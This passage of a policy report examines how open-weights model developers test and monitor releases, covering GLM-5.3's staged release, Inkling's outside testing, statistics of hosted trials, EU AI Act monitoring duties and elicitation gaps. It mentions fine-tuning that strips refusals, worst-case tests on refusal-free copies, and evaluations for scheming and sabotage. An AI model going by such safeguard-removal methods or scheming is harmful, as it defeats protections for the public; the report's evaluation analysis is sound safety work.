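| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
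| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues also looked at six models that generate images or video, including some that people often use to make deepfakes. They found mentions of selecting data for safety for two of the six, but no mention of a tampering evaluation for any of them.

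The survey measures how much developers wrote, not how good their work was. If they wrote nothing about testing, anyone who has to judge a release from its documentation still can't tell whether the model passed a private test or nobody tested it.

A larger review found much the same situation the following year. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, examined 37 open model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation methods were mostly meant for closed models and miss risks that come with open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" and checks the families against four practices, PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

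Expectations may be changing faster than practice. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 did not mention testing altered weights, but in the framework it later wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues would allow a full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and likely modifications, including maliciously fine-tuned versions. Meta also promises to test altered weights in its 2026 framework.

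Cost is one obstacle. OpenAI could draw on specialist staff, private tests and an existing training system, most of which a small developer would have to build or buy. Casper and colleagues add that companies currently have little incentive to invest in safeguards for open models. Publishing a worrying result may also make it harder for a developer to justify its planned release.

Shared tools could reduce the expense. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common framework for testing altered models and applies it to 21 open-weights models. For each combination of attack and model, the program tries a range of training settings, because an attack that fails with one setting may work with another. It also checks whether the altered model is still useful, since an attacker gains little from a model that no longer refuses but can't answer properly. A standard method would make results easier to compare,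 although a developer could then design its safeguards to resist only the attacks it includes.

Governments could require such tests or run them themselves. In the United States, however, the administration's new voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, though he acknowledges that little is publicly known about the programme. If he is right, American developers of open models face no federal review while they can still keep the weights private.

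## Trial hosting before release and the European duty to monitor afterwards

A developer that hosts a model for users before publishing the weights can read what early users ask the model to do, and can still change its mind about the release. European law now requires developers of the largest models to keep looking for problems after publication.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company had built the model by further training GLM-5.2, including on exercises in finding software vulnerabilities. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted two weeks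 to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, say that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted partners first, then opened wider access and the API, and released the weights last. Reports from the time suggest that the early stages overlapped. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the weights were still private, also lists API prices. The partners may have had a less restricted version, since The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

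The release date of the weights is also slightly uncertain. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced them on the evening of 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives 25 August. Z.ai may have uploaded the files a few days before announcing them. The trial therefore lasted either 11 or 14 days.

Z.ai's model card contains benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but nothing about what the partners or subscribers found. The remark about unexpected cyber ability concerns training, which ended before the trial. Z.ai published a count of more than 2,400 security flaws that its GLM models had discovered, but that was on launch day, so the count can't have come from the trial. The company may well have learned a lot in those two weeks, and it would have had good reason to keep unpatched vulnerabilities secret. It could still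 have published how many conversations it reviewed and whether it changed the model as a result.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told reporters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. He took Z.ai's delay as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner has an interest in the matter because Concordia wrote its framework with Z.ai, but Z.ai did delay the weights and gave a specific reason.

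Z.ai tested a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, by releasing it anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name "Ox Alpha". After Ox Alpha became popular, Z.ai acknowledged it and published the weights. An anonymous trial lets people judge the model without knowing the brand, and it can attract far more users than a programme for vetted partners. Z.ai has apparently not published any findings from this trial either.

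The two models also have different licences. Flash has the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the weights. The larger model's licence adds one condition, which noze describes. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it sells access to the model or to fine-tuning and its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into their own products or only relay requests to another host.

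Z.ai could use such a review to ask a very large hosting provider how it detects abuse. But Z.ai would learn nothing about smaller hosts or private copies, which a careful criminal would presumably use. It accepted this limit on launch day, when it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published weights.

Outsiders soon began to test them. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported on 1 October that Anthropic had found that the model could build complete exploits, and that its refusals could be weakened while it kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so an independent check would be useful. But Z.ai's partners could not have tested an altered copy, as Anthropic did, through a hosted service that only accepted prompts.

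### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the weights of Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and audio, without first giving the public a period of hosted access. Four outside organisations did have early access for testing. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) shows that people could download the weights on 15 July 2026, the day of the launch. Inkling-Small followed by the end of the month.

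Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why the company published the weights. The company argues that open models let people who know a job shape the model that helps with it, and prevent a few labs from controlling all the expertise. It judged the risk acceptable because neither model was at the frontier, and releasing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weights models.

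Among the outside testers, Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' general rules, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI examined weapons knowledge and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what other open models already allowed, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had. The company also ran its own worst-case tests on copies of the model trained to stop refusing, and reached the same conclusion.

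These results come from people who were looking for problems, and they don't cover what ordinary users did. Thinking Machines reports them more fully than Z.ai reports its trial, but it doesn't give the scores, so readers can't check its claim that they were "in line with other open-weight models".

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes a staged release for stronger models. A small group would first get access through an API, then the public would use the model under monitoring, and the weights might be released later if the evidence supported it. Thinking Machines does not specify what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it, but promises a more detailed framework. Without such criteria, it is unclear what result would count as a failed trial.

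### What two million conversations can rule out

Suppose a developer hosts a model for a few weeks and finds that nobody used it to write ransomware. Let $p$ be the true rate, meaning the chance that any one conversation involves this use. If the conversations are independent, the chance of finding no examples in $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The larger $p$ is, the less likely this becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, set the chance to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

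$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well even for small samples. For 100 conversations, the exact limit is 2.95 percent, and the rule gives 3 percent.

For two million conversations, the limit is 3 divided by 2,000,000, or 1.5 per million. If the true rate were higher, a trial of this size would contain at least one example more than 95 percent of the time. Finding none is therefore strong evidence against common misuse, but weaker reassurance about rare and serious misuse. If the service later handled ten million conversations a day from the same kinds of users, a rate of 1.5 per million would still mean 15 cases a day, or about 5,500 a year.

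The $n$ in the formula must also count only the conversations that somebody checked. OpenRouter classified about 0.25 percent of its traffic. The same share of two million conversations is 5,000, which raises the limit to 600 per million. If a filter catches only a fraction $s$ of the cases it examines, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$. A filter that examined all two million conversations but caught only one case in ten would raise the limit from 1.5 per million to 15.

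Conversations aren't independent, because one person may have hundreds of them. If a few people write ransomware repeatedly and the rest never do, it makes more sense to count people than conversations. If the two million conversations came from 50,000 people, the limit is 3 in 50,000, or 60 per million users. A programme for selected partners can rule out even less. If a developer had 20 partners and none of them discovered a particular use, then under the exact formula, up to 14 percent of similar organisations could still discover it.

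These limits apply to the hosted model and the people who used it during the trial. If the trial offered only prompting, it included no conversations with fine-tuned copies, so $n$ is zero for those copies and the rule gives no limit. For example, a prompting-only trial of Qwen2.5 would have given no limit for the reasoning that the s1 researchers brought out by fine-tuning it, however many people had chatted with the original model.

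The trial also leaves out people who wait for the weights because they don't want the developer to see what they are doing. Let $w$ be the share of later conversations that come from these people, and $q$ the rate of the worrying use among them. The overall rate is then

$$(1-w)\,p+w\,q.$$

The trial puts an upper limit on $p$ but provides no information about $q$. Suppose that 1 percent of later conversations come from people who waited, and that one in a thousand of those conversations involves ransomware. That would add 10 cases per million conversations, nearly seven times the limit from the two-million-conversation trial. A larger trial would not help, because the people who waited would still be absent.

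A trial can also be too short. Outsiders took about four months each to lengthen Llama's context and to produce s1, and even PromptLock appeared three weeks after the release of gpt-oss. A two-week trial would have ended before any of these appeared.

Letting people fine-tune a model while the developer still hosts it would reveal part of what prompting misses. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker. Customers supply their own data and write their own training procedure, but the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can monitor the work and withdraw access. Hugging Face used Tinker to train Inkling, Thinking Machines' model, further on tasks where the model acts in a simulated environment. Thinking Machines therefore had the opportunity to see how outsiders were changing its model. But Inkling's weights were already public, and anyone who preferred privacy could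 use them elsewhere. A trial of hosted fine-tuning would reveal more if it took place before the weights were released.

Compression can also affect how a model performs. Inkling needs about two terabytes of graphics memory at full precision, so many people will run smaller versions. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for training and compressing models, produced one that is 86 percent smaller than the original but less accurate. A developer could cheaply include a few compressed copies in the trial.

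### The European monitoring duty

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents.

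The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these obligations. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta announced that it would not sign, and the first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

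A rough calculation shows which open-weights models the chapter might cover. Researchers commonly estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for any one token, and Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens. This gives

$$6\times(41\times10^{9})\times(45\times10^{12})\approx1.1\times10^{25},$$

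just over the threshold. Inkling-Small uses 12 billion parameters per token. If it saw the same number of tokens, its total would be about $3.2\times10^{24}$, well below.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably below the threshold as well. An H100 processor can do at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours of training, which would give at most about $7.5\times10^{24}$ operations, and real training runs usually get less than half the maximum. This estimate leaves out any computing used to generate training data. The first Llama models, from which researchers made ChatBIT, were far smaller. The monitoring duty would therefore not cover several of the models about which outsiders have discovered the most, unless the Commission designated them.

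The Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open licence, unless the model has systemic risk. Tse and colleagues point out that developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk still have to run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The Code makes a few allowances for open weights. For example, signatories no longer have to protect a model's weights from theft once they have published them.

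The Code's Measure 3.5 deals with post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model after its release. Signatories have to gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and use it to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether their report to the EU's AI Office needs updating. If they run products based on the model, they have to monitor it there too. The measure also lists methods that signatories should take into account. The table groups most of them and considers what each could reveal about a downloaded copy:

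| Method in the Code | What it could reveal about a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties | Whatever users choose to report |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Abilities that somebody has a test for, in copies that somebody submits |
| Watching code repositories, known malware, public forums and social media | Uses that leave public traces, such as the Llama posts and PromptLock |
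| Supporting research by academics and other independent groups | Abilities that researchers look for and publish |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy cooperates |
| Collecting information on breaches of the model's terms of use | Breaches that somebody else has already discovered |

These are much the same ways that developers found out about the earlier cases, but a signatory must look for the information instead of waiting for it. That duty would have helped with ChatBIT, which was in a published paper for about five months before a reporter asked Meta about it. It probably would not have helped with Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, because they reached the press without anyone having to search for them.

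Feedback can be valuable when users have a reason to give it. According to Axios, Hugging Face announced that it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help. Z.ai learned of a use it was happy to advertise, but it would not have heard from a company that had used the model to break in somewhere.

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. Publishing the weights can satisfy part of this requirement. But if the developer has made a version with fewer safeguards, evaluators should have access to that version too, unless the model is no more dangerous than others already judged safe. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both made such versions for their tests. Access to them would let outsiders check a developer's worst-case results without repeating the training. If publishing such a version seemed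 too dangerous, evaluators could check the results on the developer's premises.

### Reporting incidents

The Code adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. To find incidents, signatories are supposed to review sources such as police reports, news coverage and research papers. They are also supposed to make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to them.

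The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Suppose an attacker uses a downloaded model to shut down a power station in January, and investigators identify the model and tell its developer in June. The developer's two days to report begin in June. The rule shortens the time between when a developer learns of an incident and when the authorities do, but it doesn't shorten the time before the developer learns of it.

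Who has to report on an altered copy depends on how large the change is. Anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with duties of their own, if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a change as large enough if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model like gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 H100-hours, while fine-tuning Qwen2.5 to make s1 took about seven.

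By that measure, almost nobody who makes a derivative model would have a duty to monitor it. This is sensible for students and hobbyists, who could hardly run a reporting system, but a small alteration with a large effect may leave no one responsible for monitoring the altered model. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weights model for harmful purposes.

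### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

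No fine or withdrawal order for an open-weights model had been widely reported by early October 2026. Two months is a short time for a new regulator, and requests for information need not become public, so this is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be. Fines may be more useful than withdrawal orders, since an order can't remove the copies people already have. The Commission would have more influence if it examined the developer's evidence before the weights were released.

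### Practical obstacles

Tse and colleagues cite NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI systems (AI 800-4), among other sources, for the lack of a central point from which to observe downloaded models. NIST recorded repeated calls for guidance, and the need is greater for downloaded models because the usual advice on monitoring depends on somebody being able to see the system running.

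According to Tse and colleagues, the conditions in a model's original licence do not reliably survive when other people upload altered copies, so a developer's request that users report incidents could be missing from the first of those copies. They also note that if monitoring reveals a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction works only where people install it.

Their framework relies on the companies that distribute and run models, which could check who their customers are and watch for abuse. Under the framework, developers should monitor a model's effects through "available feedback channels" even when the risk of releasing it is broadly acceptable. This is a modest demand, but a developer that publishes weights may not be able to do much more by itself.

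If a developer can require the largest hosting providers to pass a security review, as Z.ai's licence does, it could also require them to report serious abuse or share anonymous counts of what their filters detect. Providers might refuse or choose another model, and their customers might object. A shared rule for all developers would be easier to maintain than one company's licence.

### Conversations that users donate

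Users can also give researchers their conversations directly. In 2024 Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend described ShareLM, a browser extension that records a person's chats with language models and adds them to a public collection. Users can rate the model's answers and delete any conversation before it leaves their computer. The collection has about 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, but most come from existing datasets rather than the extension.

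Two of the largest sources of chat data attracted people by offering free access to models. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where visitors could try and compare models for free. Both attract people who are curious about chatbots or don't want to pay for one, so they would not include a hospital using a model on patient records.

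If a use never appears in 2.3 million conversations, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1.3 per million, but only among people willing to publish what they type, which excludes most people concealing trade secrets or crimes. Users also need to be able to delete conversations for privacy, and those deletions remove more of the sensitive ones.

The collection is also a poor guide to altered models. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with versions that the website hosted, and WildChat contains conversations with a closed model. A browser extension can't record the requests that malware such as LAMEHUG sends to a model, because no one types them into a web page.

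Donated conversations are still useful for finding what nobody thought to test. They contain the full text of prompts and answers, and any researcher can search them again when a new question comes up. Programs for running models on personal computers, such as LM Studio, could also let users choose to donate their conversations. If these programs also recorded which derivative produced each answer and how that derivative had been compressed, developers would get some direct evidence of what volunteers' altered copies can do.

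## Estimating what has not been found or reported

No study appears to have directly measured the share of users' discoveries about an open-weights model that its developer misses. That would require a complete list of what users have found, including findings known only to people who have chosen not to share them. Tse and colleagues call the monitoring of open models after release "methodologically underdeveloped".

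A calculation based on openly assumed numbers can't give the true share, but it still shows which assumptions affect the result most and which of them a developer could check.

### The chain from user to developer

A discovery reaches the developer through public channels only if a user makes it, writes it up and publishes it, and somebody at the company then notices. Let $F$ be the number of discoveries users have made, $w$ the share they write up, $p$ the share of those write-ups they make public, and $a$ the share of public discoveries that the developer notices. The number the developer knows about is

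$$K = F\,w\,p\,a.$$

Suppose users have made 200 discoveries, and the three shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These numbers are invented for the example.

| Step | Share that gets through | Discoveries left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by users | – | 200 | – |
| Written up | 0.2 | 40 | 160 |
| Made public | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Noticed by the developer | 0.8 | 16 | 4 |

The developer knows of 16 discoveries, or 8 percent. If its staff noticed every public discovery, it would know of 20. If users instead wrote up twice as many of their discoveries and staff noticed the same share, it would know of 32. On these numbers, prizes and easy reporting forms would help more than hiring extra staff to read forums.

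The calculation is much less useful in reverse, because a developer could hear of the same number of discoveries whether users had made few or many. If a developer has heard of 16 discoveries, the shares above imply that users have made 200. If users write up only a tenth of their discoveries and publish a quarter of those write-ups, the total is 800. If they write up 40 percent and publish all of them, it is 50.

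The averages also don't show which groups report their discoveries. Suppose hobbyists and academics made 100 of the 200 discoveries and wrote up 40 percent of them, while companies and criminals made the other 100 and wrote up none. The overall write-up rate is still 0.2, and the developer still hears of 16. But all 16 come from hobbyists and academics, so the developer learns nothing from them about what the companies and criminals found.

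A developer could measure $a$ fairly easily. It could pay someone to search thoroughly for public discoveries about an older model, then ask its staff which ones they had already heard of. If the staff knew of 20 out of 25, the estimate of $a$ would be 80 percent, with a standard error of about 8 points.

The write-up rate is harder to measure, because a survey would depend on honest answers from people who had chosen not to publish. Among little-used fine-tuned models on Hugging Face that outperformed popular ones, over 90 percent had no documentation of their best ability, which suggests that a write-up rate of 0.2 may be too high. But some makers probably didn't know what their model could do, so they had no discovery to write up.

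### Capture–recapture

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If many of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease appear in neither of two registers.

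Suppose one channel, say forum posts, lists 40 discoveries about a model. Research papers list 30, and 12 appear in both. The forum has 12 of the 30 discoveries in the papers, or 40 percent. If the papers are a fair sample of all discoveries, the forum should also have 40 percent of the total. Its 40 discoveries would then imply a total of 100:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40\times 30}{12} = 100.$$

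The two channels together list $40+30-12=58$ different discoveries, so about 42 would be missing from both.

With counts this small, chance matters a good deal. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of cases recorded in two reporting systems, uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1.$$

For the same lists this gives about 97, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 129 by the study's formula. That interval accounts for chance but not for any mistake in the method's assumptions.

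The first problem with this method is its assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four. The population must be closed, meaning that no cases join or leave during the count. Researchers must be able to match cases across the lists. The lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of getting onto each list.

People keep making discoveries about a model, so an estimate would have to cover a fixed period, such as the first year after release. It can also be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same discovery. Bloc97's change to Llama's rotary embedding and Meta's "adjusted base frequency", for example, were the same method under different names. Failing to match three of the 12 shared discoveries would raise the estimate from 100 to 133, while counting three pairs of similar but different discoveries as the same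 would lower it to 80.

Famous discoveries are a bigger problem because they tend to appear on both lists. Somebody posts a striking result on a forum, and researchers read the post and write papers about it. Suppose ten discoveries are so famous that they are certain to be on both lists. The forum also has 30 less famous ones and the papers have 20, with only two in common. The simple formula gives an estimate of $30\times20/2=300$ less famous discoveries, or 310 including the famous ones. But the full lists still contain 40 and 30 discoveries with 12 in common, as before, so applying the formula without separating out the famous ones would give $40\times30/12=100$.

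Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make the two lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), the two-list method often fails in this way in public health and demography.

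The estimate can also be too high if many people choose one channel and avoid the other, because the lists then overlap too little. Ng, for example, had intended to write a scientific paper about repeating layers in Qwen2 but published a blog post instead. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes a warning that neither independence nor equal chances of being counted "can be directly tested". A third list would help, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. For models, the third list could come from derivatives on Hugging Face. It would show whether discoveries on the forum were unusually likely to appear in papers too, although a discovery famous enough to be on all three lists would still distort the estimate.

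Capture–recapture cannot count discoveries that nobody will ever publish, however many public lists it uses. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict, states that every individual must have a chance above zero of being on a list. For a technique that a criminal keeps private, the chance may be exactly zero. Even if the estimate of 100 were accurate for discoveries that people might publish, companies and criminals could have made another 100 in secret without changing either list. These secret discoveries are probably the part of the visibility gap that worries developers most.

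Researchers don't seem to have tried capture–recapture on discoveries about language models. A developer could use it more narrowly, to estimate how much of the public record its own staff overlook. Two employees would search without comparing notes. If one found 16 public discoveries, the other found 15, and 12 were the same, the estimated total would be 20, of which they would have found 19 between them. The developer can keep the two searches independent, which it can't do for forums and papers. However, both employees would probably miss a paper in a language neither reads, as Meta's staff may have done with ChatBIT.

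### Why a public result is usually a lower bound

A developer can gauge how capable a model is at a particular task from the best published result, but not from the number of discoveries. Like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, that result is a lower bound on what the weights can do, because a better method may still do better.

This reasoning assumes that the published score reflects the model's ability. It doesn't if the model memorised the answers, as Qwen2.5 seems to have done with part of MATH-500. Hosted models can also pick up test questions from the people testing them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test samples to the models in roughly a year. Testers can avoid this with a downloaded model by keeping the questions on their own machines, but the developer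 may still train a successor on those questions if the testers publish them.

Selective reporting can inflate a score even when nobody cheats. Suppose 20 groups each make a derivative that truly solves half of all problems of some kind, and each group tests its derivative on its own 100 problems. Each score has a standard error of five points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 59 percent on average. If only that group publishes, readers will see an improvement of about nine points that is entirely luck. Testing that derivative on new problems would reveal this.

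A high score can also depend on help that ordinary users won't have. A pass@k score, which needs only one right answer in $k$ attempts, measures what the model can do for someone who can recognise that answer. Hackers usually can, because they can see whether an attack works, but patients asking for a diagnosis usually can't tell which answer is right.

After fine-tuning, it can also be unclear whether a model already had an ability or learned it from the solutions it trained on, as with s1 and LIMO. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for telling the two apart. If the solutions are as easy for outsiders to get as the weights, the release is equally dangerous in either case. The distinction matters more when the training data is rare, because the developer could then reasonably expect few people to repeat the result.

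Low published scores warrant even more caution, since many come from older models or undemanding settings. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between January 2022 and April 2026. They rated models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142 on this index, and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 150. The typical paper tested a model more than 10 points below the best one publicly available at the time.

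That gap depends heavily on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a rating, the gap was only 3.5 points. The finding about settings is more useful here because it doesn't rely on estimated dates. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether the model's reasoning was switched on. When such a paper reports that a model failed at something, a reader often can't tell whether the model was incapable or badly set up.

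### How far better elicitation moves a score

The difference between what a model does in an ordinary test and what it does with more skilful treatment is often called the elicitation gap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to express such gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ does as well with some improvement as an unimproved model trained with $C'$, the gain is

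$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

In one example, a model proposed 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, a fine-tuned copy rated them, and the program submitted the highest-rated one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The extra training used about 0.05 percent as much compute as the original training, but answering a question took about 200 times as much as before.

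"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining", a 2023 survey, found that most of the techniques it covered improved a finished model's benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The survey showed how cheaply people could improve a finished model, but its figures make poor forecasts for today's models. Several of the techniques, such as asking a model to think step by step, are now part of how reasoning models ordinarily work, so outsiders can't gain the same amount from them again.

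The figures were rough even then. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers tend to choose tests that make their own method look good. A very large gain may also mean only that more training does little to improve scores on that test. Their estimate for one combination of methods on competition mathematics was 1.2 million, and they say some estimates in that set seem implausibly high.

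More recent experiments have measured the effect directly. The s1 researchers nearly doubled Qwen2.5's score on a mathematics competition by training it on 1,000 examples. Safeguards can also hide ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that in two model families, the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grew with model size, though the test questions were harmless stand-ins.

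In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the number of tokens a model could use on one task, in some tests to 50 million or more, without changing the model's weights. When a conversation grew too long for the context window, the program replaced the earlier part with a summary. In the main experiment, models could also submit up to 999 answers per task, and in half of the runs the program told them whether each answer was right.

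The table shows how much extra tokens raised the average score on five tests:

| Test | Usual limit in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
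| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

No single correction would turn an ordinary score into a true maximum. Adding 12 points to every result would be about right for FrontierMath but badly wrong for HealthBench. Even the FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

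For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues used earlier results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at the limit, which suggests that even this high limit was too low to show their full ability.

The standard for "still improving" was lenient, though. A model met it if its score rose by at least about 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of tokens, from 25 million to 50 million, which is a rate of one point per tenfold increase. With five attempts at each of 71 challenges, two extra successes out of 355 attempts would have been enough.

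The study also shows how much a score can depend on help from the tester. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit again raised scores by 25.2 points when the program told them whether they were right, but by only 9.3 when it didn't. Even without that feedback, the program counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests.

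All twelve models in the study were closed. Open models can use extra tokens and summaries in the same way, so some of the result probably applies to them. But newer models usually did better with large budgets, so an open model some months behind the best closed ones may gain less. The study also didn't examine fine-tuning a model for a task, which outsiders can do with an open model.

### The four-to-seven-month estimate

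Elicitation also affects estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. In the best-known recent estimate for cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the open-weights models GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, with earlier closed models and put the lag at four to seven months.

The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a code. Someone with technical training but little security experience could solve 18 of them, while 8 required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

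The second part used simulated networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model that already has a foothold must work through 32 steps to take over a company's systems. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
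| The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro fell short of a closed model that was already seven months old and had not been among the best at cyber tasks, so its lag there must have been longer than seven months. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also contain no defenders, and a model can stall on them because of poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

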